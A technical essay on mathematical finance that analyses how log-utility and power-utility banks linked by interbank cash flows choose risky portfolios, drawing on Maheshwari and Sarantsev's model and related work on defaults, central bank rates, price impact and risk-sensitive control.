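*Optimal investment with insurable background risk and nonlinear portfolio allocation frictions* (2023) finds the same three cases for an investor who pays more interest on loans than they earn on savings. For a power-utility investor without cash flows, γσ² replaces σ² in each formula.

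Maheshwari and Sarantsev illustrate the formula with 30 banks, whose expected returns and volatilities they draw at random from between 10% and 20%. The banks borrow between 2 and 12 times their own capital when the interest rate is zero, and none of them borrows when it is 20%. The high leverage at a zero rate relies on continuous, costless trading.

### What flows do to defaults

The flows do not affect how much a bank borrows, but they reduce its risk of default. In one simulation of the 30 banks, Maheshwari and Sarantsev set the flow rate at 10 between any two of the first ten banks and at 0.5 for every other pair. The wealth of the first ten stayed closer together, and fewer of them defaulted.

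They then simulated 100 banks with correlated portfolios at flow rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, running 1,000 simulations for each rate. A bank defaults if its log wealth ever falls below −1, which means losing 63% of its wealth if it starts with log wealth of zero. Defaults became less common as the flow rate rose. The results appear only as curves, but a calculation for the example stock shows how large the effect can be.

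Suppose 100 banks start with equal wealth and borrow at 2%, so each holds 150% of its wealth in a stock like the one in the example. Over ten years, the average gain in log wealth is 0.65 at every flow rate, because the banks are identical and the expected flows between them are zero. The flows reduce only the spread around this average.

| Flow rate c | Standard deviation of log wealth, independent stocks | Chance of ending with less than half, independent stocks | Standard deviation of log wealth, correlation 0.5 | Chance of ending with less than half, correlation 0.5 |
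|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 7.8% | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | under 0.001% | 0.71 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.23 | under 0.001% | 0.69 | 2.6% |

Moderate flows remove almost all the risk of a large loss when the stocks are independent. When the stocks are correlated, much of the risk remains, and doubling the flow rate from 0.5 to 1 hardly reduces it, because flows can spread a loss that hits one bank but not one that hits them all. The average log wealth does not depend on the flow rate, as Carmona and colleagues found in the original model.

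In this example, a log bank's expected final log wealth is 0.65 with or without flows. The bank would not pay to join the network, even though joining makes its default much less likely, because its objective does not include the default threshold.

Correlation also changes how defaults cluster. In another set of 5,000 simulations, without flows, Maheshwari and Sarantsev gave 100 banks the same expected return and volatility, both 10%. As the correlation between the banks' portfolios rose, it became more likely that over 60 banks would default, and also more likely that fewer than five would. This is expected, because a high correlation makes banks tend to fail or survive together but does not change any single bank's chance of default. At a zero interest rate that chance is about 18%, so on average about 18 of the 100 banks default.

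Maheshwari and Sarantsev prove that if flows link every bank to every other, directly or through other banks, the gaps between the banks' log wealths settle over time into a stable normal distribution, even if some banks have better investments. With a uniform flow rate of 0.5, a bank whose log wealth would grow one percentage point a year faster than the average without flows ends up about 2% richer than the average, in log terms. If the banks form two groups with no flows between them, the groups' log wealths drift apart.

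### The central bank's interest rate

The central bank in this model knows how the banks will respond to r, and chooses r to maximise the expected value of −e^(−λȲ(T)), where λ is positive. Maheshwari and Sarantsev call this exponential utility. It is also power utility over the geometric mean of the banks' wealth, e^Ȳ, with γ = 1 + λ. The central bank's relative risk aversion is therefore higher than the banks' by λ.

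The best interest rate does not depend on the flow rates, for two reasons. The banks' portfolios do not depend on them, and the flows cancel in the average. For each pair of banks, c_ij(Y_j − Y_i) and c_ji(Y_i − Y_j) add up to zero when c_ij = c_ji. At a constant interest rate, Ȳ is therefore a Brownian motion with a growth rate g(r) and a variance s²(r) per year, neither of which contains the flow rates. The central bank chooses the r that maximises

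g(r) − λs²(r)/2.

As this is the same problem at every date, the best rate is constant.

If all the banks hold the example stock, the best policy is either a zero rate or a rate high enough to stop them borrowing. For λ below ⅓, the central bank sets r = 0 and the banks hold 200% in stock. For λ above ⅓, it sets r at 4% or more and they hold 100%. An intermediate rate is never best. At λ = ⅓, for instance, the quantity to be maximised is 5.3% at a rate of either 0% or 4%, but only 5% at a rate of 2%.

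Diversification makes the central bank more willing to encourage borrowing. If 30 banks hold independent stocks with the same expected return and volatility as the example stock, the variance of the average is a thirtieth as large, so the threshold for λ rises from ⅓ to 10. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two stocks, the threshold is about 0.65. When the banks' expected returns and volatilities differ, there is no general formula for intermediate values of λ. Maheshwari and Sarantsev simulated such a case and were surprised to find that the best rate still jumped only once as λ increased.

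Changing the central bank's interest rate may also have no effect. If μ is below σ² for every bank, none wants to borrow even at a zero rate. Maheshwari and Sarantsev compare this with a liquidity trap, in which lower interest rates fail to stimulate the economy.

The result for the central bank requires stronger assumptions than the result for the banks. If the flow rates between two banks differed by direction, each bank would still ignore them, because the random-walk argument requires only that no rate is negative. But the flows would no longer cancel in the average, so the central bank would generally have to consider them. Maheshwari and Sarantsev expect flow rates to affect the best interest rate in practice.

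A central bank that cared about defaults would also have to consider the cash flows, because they make defaults less likely. *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2023) adds a regulator to the model of Carmona and colleagues. In one version, the regulator is penalized when banks default. The paper solves the resulting problem numerically.

### Flows that do not balance in money

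In these models, the payments between banks balance in logarithms but not in dollars, although the amount one bank pays should equal the amount another receives. Suppose two banks have $100 and $200, and the flow rate is 0.5. Their log wealths differ by 0.69, so each is 0.35 from the average, and the flows change each bank's log wealth at a rate of 0.17 a year. The poorer bank therefore receives money at a rate of $17 a year, while the richer one pays $35. The difference, roughly $17 a year, leaves the banking system.

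Maheshwari and Sarantsev acknowledge this and suggest that the difference comes from the rest of the economy or goes to it, depending on its sign. With symmetric flow rates, however, it can only go out. The total flow into all the banks, in money, is

−(1/2N) Σ_i Σ_j c_ij(X_i − X_j)(Y_i − Y_j),

where X_i is bank i's wealth. The richer of any two banks also has the higher log wealth, so the product of the two differences is never negative.

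The loss can be large. Without flows, the total wealth of a very large group of banks that borrow at 2% and hold 150% of their wealth in independent stocks like the one in the example grows by 11% a year. With any positive flow rate, growth eventually falls to 6.5%, and the other 4.5 percentage points go to the rest of the economy. A higher flow rate makes growth fall sooner, but no further. Part of the stability in the simulations therefore comes from taking money from successful banks without giving all of it to the others.

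The average log wealth does not reflect this loss, which is another reason the central bank can ignore the flow rates. The flow rates would matter if the central bank cared about the total amount of money in the system. Maheshwari and Sarantsev admit that average log wealth is a somewhat non-standard measure of the system's size, but they follow earlier work in using it.

In *Systemic Risk and Interbank Lending*, Sun (2016) instead makes the flows proportional to differences in money. Every payment goes from one bank to another, so the flows cancel exactly in total reserves. But Sun's banks choose only how much to borrow from or lend to a central bank, not how much to invest in risky assets, so the model does not show how a log investor should respond to flows that balance in money.

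## Flows and market effects that a log investor must respond to

Banks with log utility can ignore the flows between them because those flows are linear in log wealth and add no noise of their own. The bank model also excludes outside income and assumes that investors do not affect the stock's return. We can change these assumptions one at a time to see which ones the result depends on. Formulas below without a named source are original calculations from the wealth equation. They use the stock in the running example, with μ = 0.08, σ = 0.2 and a best holding of 200% for a log investor.

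### Flows that move with the stock

Suppose that clients pay money into a fund in proportion to its size, at an average rate f, but that the flow also has random variation:

dX/X = π(μ dt + σ dW) + f dt + σ_F dB.

Here σ_F is the volatility of the flow, and B is a Brownian motion that has correlation ρ with the stock's noise W. If clients tend to add money when the stock rises, ρ is positive.

The variance of the fund's growth is now π²σ² + 2πρσσ_F + σ_F², and Itô's formula takes half of it off the growth of log wealth. The middle term depends on the portfolio as well as the flow. Setting the derivative μ − πσ² − ρσσ_F to zero gives

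π = μ/σ² − ρσ_F/σ.

With σ_F = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the best holding falls from 200% to 175%. The flow already behaves like a 25% holding of stock, so the manager buys only the other 175%. With ρ = −0.5, the best holding is 225%. If ρ is zero, the noise in the flow lowers growth by half a percentage point a year, and the manager can't reduce that loss by changing the portfolio.

Ignoring the flow would reduce this manager's growth by only 0.125 percentage points a year. The flow matters more to cautious investors because, with constant parameters, a power investor subtracts the same 25 percentage points from a smaller Merton fraction. For an investor with γ = 5, the stock allocation falls from 40% to 15%.

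The new rule is still myopic, since it uses only current returns and covariances, but it is not interaction-independent. Suppose all banks hold the same stock, and each swaps a quarter of its percentage gain or loss for a quarter of the group's average. A log bank wants a total exposure of 200%, including the swap. If the others hold 200%, it should too. If they hold 100%, it should hold 233%, and if they hold 300%, it should hold 167%. In equilibrium all the banks hold 200%, as they would without the swap, but each needs to know what the others hold to work out its best portfolio.

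### Flows that are not linear in log wealth

Now suppose the flow has no noise, but changes log wealth at a rate φ(Y) that need not be linear. With V(t, y) as the value function, the HJB equation is

0 = V_t + max over π of [(πμ − π²σ²/2 + φ(y))V_y + ½π²σ²V_yy],

and the best risky fraction is

π = (μ/σ²) × V_y/(V_y − V_yy),

as long as V_y and V_y − V_yy are both positive. When φ is linear, so is V. Then V_yy is zero and the formula gives μ/σ² again. Otherwise, the log investor behaves for the moment like someone whose relative risk aversion is 1 − V_yy/V_y.

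To see how large the effect can be, suppose a log bank makes one bet on the earlier asset, which is equally likely to return +20% or −10%, and flows then reduce the bank's gain or loss in log wealth.

| Effect of the flows | Best holding |
|---|---|
| None | 250% |
| Halve both gains and losses | 250% |
| Halve losses only | 500% |
| Halve gains only | 0% |

Halving both gains and losses is a linear rule, like the flows in the bank model. Giving money only to losers makes V convex around the starting point, so the bank takes more risk, while taking money only from winners makes V concave. The best holding is no longer myopic in general, because V depends on the time left and on how the flows will behave later.

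Flows that balance in money, as in Sun's model, are also non-linear in log wealth. If a bank with wealth X receives c(X̄ − X) dollars a year, where X̄ is average wealth, its log wealth changes at the rate c(X̄/X − 1). With a great many banks and independent stocks, X̄ is predictable. The bank then has a known income of cX̄ and pays a proportional charge of cX. Define H(t) by

H′ = −c(H + X̄), with H(T) = 0.

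Adding this to the equation for X shows that X + H changes only through the return on the bank's stock and a charge at rate c. A proportional charge does not affect a log investor's choice, so the best dollar amount of stock is (μ/σ²)(X + H).

With a flow rate of 0.5, one year to go and average wealth of $100, H is about $74 in equilibrium, so a bank with $100 holds 347% of its wealth in stock rather than 200%. A bank with $50 holds 494%, because it expects the others to help it, and a bank with $200 holds 274%. If the other banks held only cash, H would be $65 and the bank with $100 would hold 330%. These banks therefore respond to the flow rate, the horizon, their own wealth and one another's portfolios. The banks in Maheshwari and Sarantsev's model can ignore all four because the flows between them balance in logarithms.

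This equilibrium does not exist when more than about three years and four months remain. Banks that borrow against future flows raise the average wealth that all banks expect, which raises the flows they can borrow against.

### Income and liabilities with a market price

An income from outside the group has the same effect. Like the future wages considered earlier, a certain income worth H today counts as wealth if the investor can borrow against it. A log investor with savings X therefore holds (μ/σ²)(X + H) dollars of stock. With μ/σ² = 2, X = $100 and H = $50, they hold $300 of stock, or 300% of savings. If they owe payments worth $50, so that H = −$50, they hold $100, or 100% of savings. An investor with no outside income or payments would hold these same shares of savings in stock with γ = ⅔ and γ = 2, respectively.

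If the income rises and falls with the stock, part of H is already a stock holding. Let η be the volatility of the income, and suppose all of its noise comes from the stock. The best amount is then

(μ/σ²)(X + H) − (η/σ)H.

With η = 0.1, the investor with the $50 income holds $275 of stock rather than $300. The investor with the $50 liability holds $125 rather than $100, because a larger stock holding helps cover payments that grow when the stock rises.

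Donisch and Knochenhauer (2025), in *An Explicit Solution for the Problem of Optimal Investment with Random Endowment*, prove this rule for power utility. Their investor receives income at a rate E_t, which follows a geometric Brownian motion with the same noise as the stock, and the best risky fraction is

π_t = π_M + β(t)(π_M − η/σ)E_t/X_t,

where π_M is the Merton fraction and β(t)E_t is the market value of the remaining income. If the income has an expected growth rate g and the interest rate is zero, β(t) = (e^(k(T−t)) − 1)/k with k = g − ημ/σ. The proof uses state prices. The investor's best final wealth is the same as if they had sold all the income at the start and invested the proceeds. Their utility function formally excludes γ = 1, but setting γ = 1 in the formula gives the log rule above.

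The table applies the formula to an investor with $100 in savings and an income of $5 a year, which has an expected growth rate of 2% and a volatility of 10%.

| Years left | Value of income | Stock, γ = 1 | Stock, γ = 3 | Stock, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 200% | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | $45 | 268% | 74% | 35% |
| 25 | $98 | 348% | 83% | 30% |
| 40 | $138 | 407% | 90% | 26% |

The horizon now matters even to a log investor. Its effect has the opposite sign for the investor with γ = 5, whose income carries more stock risk than they would choose if they were investing its value themselves. Donisch and Knochenhauer point out that income raises the stock holding when γη is below μ/σ and lowers it when γη is above. For this stock, the threshold for income volatility is 40% for a log investor and 8% for an investor with γ = 5.

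A large fall in the stock can make the log investor's savings negative, leaving only future income to back the debt. Few lenders would accept wages as security on that scale, so a real log investor with a job would probably hold less stock.

### Payments that nobody can fully hedge

Wages and pension liabilities usually carry risks that traded assets cannot hedge, in which case H has no single market price. Suppose a log investor has $100 and will owe a sum that averages $50, does not depend on the stock's return, and becomes known only after trading ends. Just before trading ends, the best amount to hold in stock is as follows.

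| Possible liability | Best amount of stock |
|---|---|
| $50 for certain | $100 |
| $45 or $55, equally likely | $98 |
| $20 or $80, equally likely | $47 |

A small uncertainty about a future payment hardly changes the investor's stock holding, but a large one halves it, because the investor must be able to pay the $80. Uncertain income reduces the holding by less. An investor who will receive either $20 or $80 holds $277 of stock, compared with $300 if the income is certain to be $50.

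Anthropelos, Kardaras and Stefanakis (2025), in *Log-Optimality with Small Liability Stream*, study a log investor with continuing payments of this kind. Exact solutions are generally unavailable even in simple models, so they assume that the payments are small compared with wealth. The investor starts with one unit of wealth and owes ε units of the liability. They measure everything relative to log-optimal wealth, as in the numéraire property, and split the total liability into its expected value, a part Δ that trading can reproduce, and a remainder that it cannot. The investor's trading gains should then be

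εΔ + ε²Γ + smaller terms.

The first term hedges all the risk that the investor can hedge. In a complete market, it is the exact answer and there is no second term. Γ appears only when some risk cannot be hedged. It is the part of the square of this remaining risk that trading can reproduce, so it gives the investor more money when the unhedgeable risk is greater.

In the worked example, the liability is paid forever at a rate that fluctuates around an average and has correlation ρ with the stock. The second term is proportional to 1 − ρ², so it is zero when the stock and the liability are perfectly correlated. Otherwise it lowers the stock holding, because the liability risk that the stock cannot hedge is largest relative to wealth after the stock has fallen.

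Their expansion also gives the cost of the risk. If the liability has an expected cost of 10% of wealth and the unhedgeable part has a standard deviation of 5%, the investor would pay about 10.14% of wealth to be rid of the liability. When the liability is small, the hedge matters much more than the correction for incompleteness. In the infinite-horizon case, the investor still has to value every future payment, so the portfolio is not myopic in the sense used here. Anthropelos and colleagues call this case "myopic" because the horizon drops out.

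When the payments are large, the usual approach is numerical. Chen, Mereu and Stelzer (2018), in *Optimal investment with time-varying stochastic endowments*, consider a power investor who pays random contributions into a pension fund. Doubling both savings and contributions doubles final wealth, so only their ratio and the time left affect the best risky fraction. This removes one variable from the HJB equation, but they still find no formula for its solution.

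In the example, the saver has γ = 2 and 20 years to go. The stock has an expected return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, which makes the Merton fraction 50%. Contributions grow at 2% a year, with a volatility of 13% and a correlation of −0.5 with the stock. The saver holds more than 50% in stock at first, then moves toward 50% as savings outgrow contributions or retirement nears. With zero correlation, the saver still holds more than the Merton fraction because future contributions cushion losses. With a correlation of 0.95, the holding can fall below the Merton fraction.

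Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the contributions can be worth. With these numbers, the saver is no better off than someone with no contributions and extra savings of 28.3 times the current annual contribution. This limit is higher than the expected total of the contributions, which is 24.6 times the current annual contribution, because contributions that tend to rise when the stock falls also work as insurance.

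### Price impact

So far, investors have had no effect on the stock. Suppose instead that when a large group holds an average risky fraction m, the expected return rises from μ to μ + λm. No single investor can change m, so each treats it as given and holds (μ + λm)/σ². In equilibrium all of them hold the average, which gives

π = μ/(σ² − λ), if λ is below σ².

| Price impact λ | Equilibrium holding | Expected return |
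|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 267% | 10.7% |
| 0.02 | 400% | 16% |
| 0.03 | 800% | 32% |

Each investor is myopic, but their portfolio depends on what everyone else holds. With λ = 0.01, an average holding of 200% raises the expected return to 10%, and at that return everyone wants to hold 250%. That raises the expected return again, so everyone wants 262.5%. Each increase in the holding is λ/σ² times the previous one, here a quarter, and the holding settles at 267%.

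If λ is above σ², each step is larger than the last. The formula then gives a negative fraction, at which everyone sells short because everyone else's short positions have made the expected return negative. This fraction is consistent, but any small change in the average would drive investors further from it. At λ = σ² there is no solution.

An investor who is large enough to move the average also counts the effect of their own holding. With λ = 0.01, a single investor would hold 400%, each of ten equal investors would hold 276%, and the figure approaches 267% as the group grows. *Multidimensional quadratic BSDEs with weak interactions and their applications in mean-field games* (2026) proves this kind of convergence in a more general price-impact model with common noise. (A BSDE, or backward stochastic differential equation, starts from a random outcome at the final date and works back to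 the present.)

Zhang (2026), in *Mean-Field Quadratic BSDEs and Related Mean-Field Portfolio Games of Controls*, studies the version without common noise. The investors have exponential utility, −e^(−ηX), choose dollar amounts and owe random sums at the end. Each has their own stock, and the group's average holding m, in dollars, adds directly to every stock's expected return b. For a given m, the best amount is

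(b + m)/(ησ²) + Z/σ,

where Z comes from a BSDE and measures how the investor's liability responds to the noise in their stock. If b and σ are constant and nobody has a liability, the equilibrium holding is b/(ησ² − 1). It requires ησ² to be above 1, just as the log formula requires σ² to be above λ.

When investors have liabilities, each investor's hedging affects how much stock the others hold. If ησ² = 2 and the average investor wants another $1 of stock as a hedge, average holdings rise by $2, because the hedging also raises expected returns. The equation for Z therefore contains the average of Z, both multiplied by Z and squared. Zhang proves that this equation has a unique solution, and the game a unique equilibrium, if the liabilities do not respond too strongly to shocks. Common noise would add another squared term, which the main theorem does not cover.

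Log investors without liabilities need no such equation, even if expected returns and volatilities vary randomly. When the variation is independent across investors, the average holding is

m = E[μ/σ²]/(1 − λE[1/σ²]),

provided the denominator is positive. Suppose that half of the investors have a stock with an expected return of 4% before price impact, and half have one with 12%. With λ = 0.01, the average holding is still 267%. The first half hold 167% and the second half 367%.

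The equilibrium is harder to find when investors also care about their relative wealth. *Nash equilibria for relative investors with (non)linear price impact* (2023) gives an explicit equilibrium for log and power utility when price impact is linear, but only among strategies that keep a constant fraction in stock. The paper also reports parameter values for which a game with price impact has no Nash equilibrium.

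In reality, buying a stock mostly pushes its price up once, but in these models the expected return stays high for as long as people hold the stock. The size of the effect in the table is therefore not a forecast.

### Cross-holdings

Firms can also invest in one another. In *Mean Field Game of Mutual Holding with common noise* (2024), Bassou, Djete and Touzi model a very large group of firms, each with its own business. Each firm passes on part of its gains and losses to the other firms that hold its shares.

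Without common noise, a holding spread over many firms has no risk, so each firm would look only at expected returns and buy either as much as the rules allow or nothing. Common noise restores the usual trade-off between risk and return. It also requires every firm's expected return to equal its common volatility σ₀ times a number s that is the same for all firms. If two groups of firms had the same exposure to common noise but different expected returns, a firm could buy the group with the higher expected return, short the other and make a riskless profit.

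A firm then chooses only its total exposure a to the common noise. With log utility, the part of its growth rate that it controls is sa − a²/2, so its best exposure is a = s, whatever the other firms do. But cross-holdings only redistribute the common risk among firms, so the average exposure must stay at σ₀, the level that comes from the firms' own businesses. Bassou and colleagues show that an equilibrium of the form they study exists if and only if s = σ₀.

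Equivalently, equilibrium among log firms requires the expected return sσ₀ divided by the common variance σ₀² to equal 1. Each log firm must want 100% of its wealth in the common risk, because that is all there is to hold. With the return and volatility of the example stock, every log firm would want 200%, and there is no equilibrium because s is fixed in advance. In most market models, prices would adjust until demand matched supply. With constant parameters, power utility requires the Merton fraction to equal 1, which the example stock satisfies for γ = 2. When s and the volatilities are random, the power-utility condition contains an extra term from a BSDE, while the log condition stays the same.

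If the condition holds, there are many equilibria. For any level of cross-holding k above −1, firm-specific volatility goes from ν to ν/(1 + k), so it falls only if k is positive. With ν = 0.3, raising k from 0 to 1 increases the growth of log wealth by 3.4 points a year. But no firm can achieve this alone, because its specific risk falls only when others buy its shares. So an equilibrium in which no firm buys another's shares is just as stable as one in which everyone is better off.

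### Which assumption each case breaks

| Case | Assumption it breaks | Log investor's choice | Myopic? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy flows in proportion to wealth | Flows do not move with the stock | μ/σ² − ρσ_F/σ | Yes | Original calculation |
| Non-linear flows | Flows are linear in log wealth | (μ/σ²) × V_y/(V_y − V_yy) | Generally no | Original calculation |
| Income or liability with a market price | There are no fixed money payments | (μ/σ²)(X + H) − (η/σ)H, in dollars | No | Original calculation; Donisch and Knochenhauer for power utility |
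| Unhedgeable income or liability | Investors can trade every risk | Usually no exact formula | No | Anthropelos and colleagues for small liabilities |
| Price impact | Holdings do not affect returns | μ/(σ² − λ) in equilibrium | Yes | Original calculation; Zhang for exponential utility |
| Cross-holdings | Investors can take any amount of risk at a fixed price | Common exposure s, with an equilibrium only if s = σ₀ | Yes | Bassou and colleagues |

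## Power utility in the same bank model

The best portfolio for a bank with power utility has a fairly simple explicit solution, at least when the interest rate is zero and expected returns, volatilities and flow rates do not vary randomly. Maheshwari and Sarantsev could not find the best portfolio for a bank with CRRA utility, and wrote that an explicit solution is "probably impossible" for utility functions other than the logarithm. The formulas and numerical examples below are original calculations unless a source is named.

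### Where the linear value function fails

For a log bank, the value function V is a weighted sum of the banks' log wealths. This form works because V must equal the bank's utility at the final date, and log utility is y_i, the bank's own log wealth. Power utility is e^(py_i)/p, which no linear function of log wealth can equal.

Once V is curved, its second derivatives are no longer zero, and the covariances between stocks stay in the HJB equation.

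### An exponential value function

Since power utility is an exponential of log wealth, we can try the same for the value function:

V = (1/p) exp(p[g_i0(t) + Σ_j g_ij(t) y_j]).

The expression in square brackets has the same form as the log bank's value function. Maheshwari and Sarantsev use an exponential value function only for the central bank, whose problem has one variable, the average log wealth.

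The first derivative of V with respect to y_j is p g_ij V, and the second derivative with respect to y_j and y_k is p² g_ij g_ik V. Substituting these into the HJB equation and dividing by pV, which is always positive, gives

0 = g_i0′ + Σ_j g_ij′ y_j + max over π_i of { Σ_j g_ij [h_j(π_j) + (1/N) Σ_k c_jk(y_k − y_j)] + (p/2) Σ_j Σ_k g_ij g_ik π_jπ_k a_jk }.

Only the last term is new, and it does not contain wealth. The terms that do contain wealth are the same as for a log bank, so the weights g_ij are the same too. Setting the derivative with respect to π_i to zero gives

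π_i = [μ_i + p Σ_{j≠i} g_ij π_j a_ij] / [σ_i²(1 − p g_ii)].

This is a maximum because p is below 1 and g_ii is at most 1. For p = 0, the optimal fraction is the log fraction μ_i/σ_i². At the final date, g_ii is 1 and the other weights are zero, so the optimal fraction is then the Merton fraction.

The derivation assumes that the other banks choose their fractions for every date in advance. Bank i's best fraction then also depends only on the date, so the banks' choices can form a Nash equilibrium. If the banks differ, the formula gives one linear equation per bank at each date. These equations have exactly one solution if every bank has γ above 1 and the flow rates are constant and symmetric.

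We can check the formula without the HJB equation. When all the banks choose their fractions in advance, bank i's final log wealth is normally distributed, with mean m and variance v. Its expected utility is (1/p) exp(p[m + pv/2]), so the bank should maximise m + pv/2. For γ = 3, this is the mean minus the variance. Writing m and v as integrals over time and differentiating gives the same π_i.

Strategies that react to gains and losses do no better. By Itô's formula, the flows cancel in the weighted sum Σ_j g_ijY_j, which equals Y_i at the final date. The rest of the proof is the same as for the Merton fraction, with a random factor whose mean is 1 under any bounded strategy.

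Maheshwari and Sarantsev's equations contain two apparent errors that do not affect their log result but would change the power-utility result. Their HJB equation multiplies each covariance by one bank's risky fraction instead of both. At the final date, a bank with γ = 3 would therefore put 100% in the example stock instead of the Merton fraction of 67%. The second error, the wrong index in their equation for the weights described earlier, would give the Merton fraction at every horizon, as if the flows had no effect.

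### Identical banks

Suppose that all the banks have the same γ and the same flow rate c, and that their stocks have the same expected return and volatility and a correlation of ρ with one another. With a very large number of banks and a time τ left, the equilibrium fraction is

π = μ / (σ²[1 − p(ρ + (1−ρ)e^(−cτ))]).

The table shows the result for the example stock with c = 1 and ρ = 0.

| Risk aversion γ | At the final date | One year before | Two years before | Five years before |
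|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400% | 245% | 215% | 201% |
| 1 (log utility) | 200% | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| 3 | 67% | 115% | 157% | 197% |
| 5 | 40% | 81% | 130% | 195% |

Five years before the final date, all four banks hold nearly the same amount of stock. As the date approaches, the cautious ones sell, while the one with γ = 0.5 buys. Holdings depend on the flow rate c and the remaining time τ only through their product cτ, so at a flow rate of 0.5 the banks would reach the same holdings with twice as much time remaining.

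A bank with power utility is therefore not myopic in this model, although it would be if it invested alone in the same market. It isn't interaction-independent either, because its holding depends on the flow rate.

In a smaller group, the holdings do not get as close to the log fraction. A bank's weight on its own log wealth never falls below 1/N, so e^(−cτ) becomes 1/N + (1 − 1/N)e^(−cτ). With ten banks, a bank with γ = 3 never holds more than 167%.

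### Why flows make a power bank invest like a log bank

With c = 1 and a year to go, a bank that gains 1% today expects to be only about 0.37% richer at the end, because the rest flows to other banks. Its final wealth is therefore proportional to its current wealth raised to the power 0.37. For γ = 3, utility depends on final wealth to the power −2, which makes it depend on current wealth to the power −0.74. The bank invests like someone with a relative risk aversion of 1.74, who would hold 115%.

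With independent stocks and a very large group, the bank's effective risk aversion is

1 + (γ − 1)e^(−cτ).

Over a long horizon this approaches 1, whether γ is above or below 1. The risk aversion of a bank with log utility stays at 1 because the flows multiply log wealth by a constant.

If the bank keeps a share w of each gain or loss in log wealth, its growth rate counts w times as much towards the mean of final log wealth, but its noise counts only w² times as much towards the variance. At w = 0.1, the benefit of growth falls by 90% and the penalty for variance by 99%. The bank then invests mostly for growth, which is a log bank's only goal.

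The difference from the Merton fraction is a form of hedging demand. When its stock falls, the bank can expect more money from the others later, so the flows act as insurance. A bank with γ above 1 can therefore hold more stock. One year before the end, the bank with γ = 3 holds 115.2% in stock, which is the Merton fraction of 66.7% plus a hedging demand of 48.6 percentage points (the figures are rounded).

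### Correlated stocks

The insurance works less well if the banks tend to lose money at the same time. The next table shows holdings for γ = 3 and c = 1.

| Correlation ρ | At the final date | One year before | Five years before | Long-horizon limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 115% | 197% | 200% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 97% | 132% | 133% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

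At a correlation of 1, the flow rate disappears from the equilibrium formula. A bank still passes on part of each loss, but it takes on an equal part of the other banks' losses, which are just as large and happen at the same moment, so its risk is the same as if it had no flows.

The bank's best holding still depends on what the others hold. Suppose ρ is 1 and a bank with γ = 3 has one year left. If the others hold 67% of their wealth in the stock, it should do the same. If they hold only cash, it should hold 115%. If they are log investors holding 200%, it should short stock worth 30% of its wealth, because the flows already give it more stock risk than it wants. A log bank would hold 200% in all three cases.

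### What the flows are worth

Unlike a log bank, a power bank with γ above 1 gains from joining the network, because the flows reduce the spread of its final log wealth. Suppose a very large group of banks with γ = 3 start with $100 each, hold independent stocks and invest for five years. Without flows, the best strategy is as good as ending with $114 for certain. With a flow rate of 1, this certain amount rises to $124 if all the banks keep 67% of their wealth in stocks, and to $142 if they all adjust their holdings to the equilibrium formula. More than half of the benefit comes from the extra risk that the flows allow the banks to take by insuring them.

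The banks could do slightly better by agreeing on a common policy. When a bank invests more, it raises the growth of the others through the flows, but its specific risk is spread so thinly that it barely affects them. A bank acting alone ignores this benefit, so one year before the end it holds 115%, whereas the best common policy would be 157%. Cooperating over the five years would gain each bank only about $1. Log banks would gain nothing, since the portfolio each chooses for itself is also the best common one.

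### Risk-sensitive control

The closest published results come from risk-sensitive control, a branch of control theory in which the decision maker's attitude to risk appears explicitly in the objective. Davis and Lleo (2010), in *Jump-Diffusion Risk-Sensitive Asset Management I*, describe the standard objective as maximising

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θF)],

where F is a random reward and θ is positive. For small θ this is approximately the mean of F minus θ/2 times its variance. They credit Bielecki and Pliska with turning this into a practical method of portfolio selection by using log wealth as the reward. Since e^(−θ log X) is X^(−θ), the investor then has power utility with p = −θ, or γ = 1 + θ. The bank's problem is therefore a risk-sensitive control problem in which the quantity with a random path is log wealth.

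Davis and Lleo allow the interest rate on cash to be a linear function of several random factors. The flows in the bank model resemble such an interest rate, because they add to a bank's growth at a rate that is linear in the banks' log wealths. But an investor in Davis and Lleo's model cannot influence the factors, whereas a bank's own log wealth helps determine its flows.

In *Relationship between Maximum Principle and Dynamic Programming Principle* (2025), a random factor affects the expected return on a stock. Like the power bank's, the best holding is a Merton fraction plus a hedging demand, with θ + 1 in place of γ. The value function is quadratic in the factor because the highest attainable growth rate contains the square of the expected return. In the bank model, the flows do not change the expected return on any stock, so a linear exponent is enough.

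In *Deep Fictitious Play for Finding Markovian Nash Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games*, Han and Hu (2019) study a risk-sensitive version of the lending game of Carmona and colleagues, in which banks choose how much to borrow from a central bank. Each bank minimises the expected exponential of its costs. Because the costs are quadratic, Han and Hu guess a value function that is the exponential of a quadratic function of all the log reserves. This leaves a system of linked differential equations, with one matrix for each bank, which they solve numerically.

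Han and Hu use this solution to test a neural-network method in which each bank repeatedly works out its best response to the others' latest strategies. For ten banks with different attitudes to risk, the relative squared error in the value function was 1.4%. The banks in this game control only the drift of their reserves, not the volatility. Han and Hu suggest games with controlled volatility for future work, and the power bank's problem is one such case with a known formula.

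Ren and Firoozi (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, solve a version with very many banks, all exposed to common shocks. A bank's best borrowing rate is linear in its own log reserve and in the average log reserve. They find that risk aversion makes individual and system-wide defaults less likely. Unlike the power-utility banks, these banks cannot buy more stock when flows make them safer.

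*Robust mean field control* (2026) describes another way in which risk aversion can lose its effect in a large group. If each agent has its own independent noise, averaging their outcomes before applying the measure of risk gives a result that becomes predictable as the group grows, so risk aversion no longer matters. The paper therefore proposes a different measure. In the bank model, each bank still cares about its own wealth, but over a long horizon the flows average out much of the noise across banks.

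Much of the literature on risk-sensitive control concerns growth over an infinite horizon. Davis and Lleo point out that this is of little use to an investment manager, because the manager could do anything up to a fixed date and still have an optimal strategy. The objective would also fail to capture the caution of the power banks. With independent stocks and a very large group, the flows keep the variance of log wealth from growing without limit, so its effect on the average annual result vanishes over time. Holding 200% in stock forever would then be optimal for every γ, but a bank with γ = 3 and a real final date should sell most of that stock in the last few years.

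### What the formula requires

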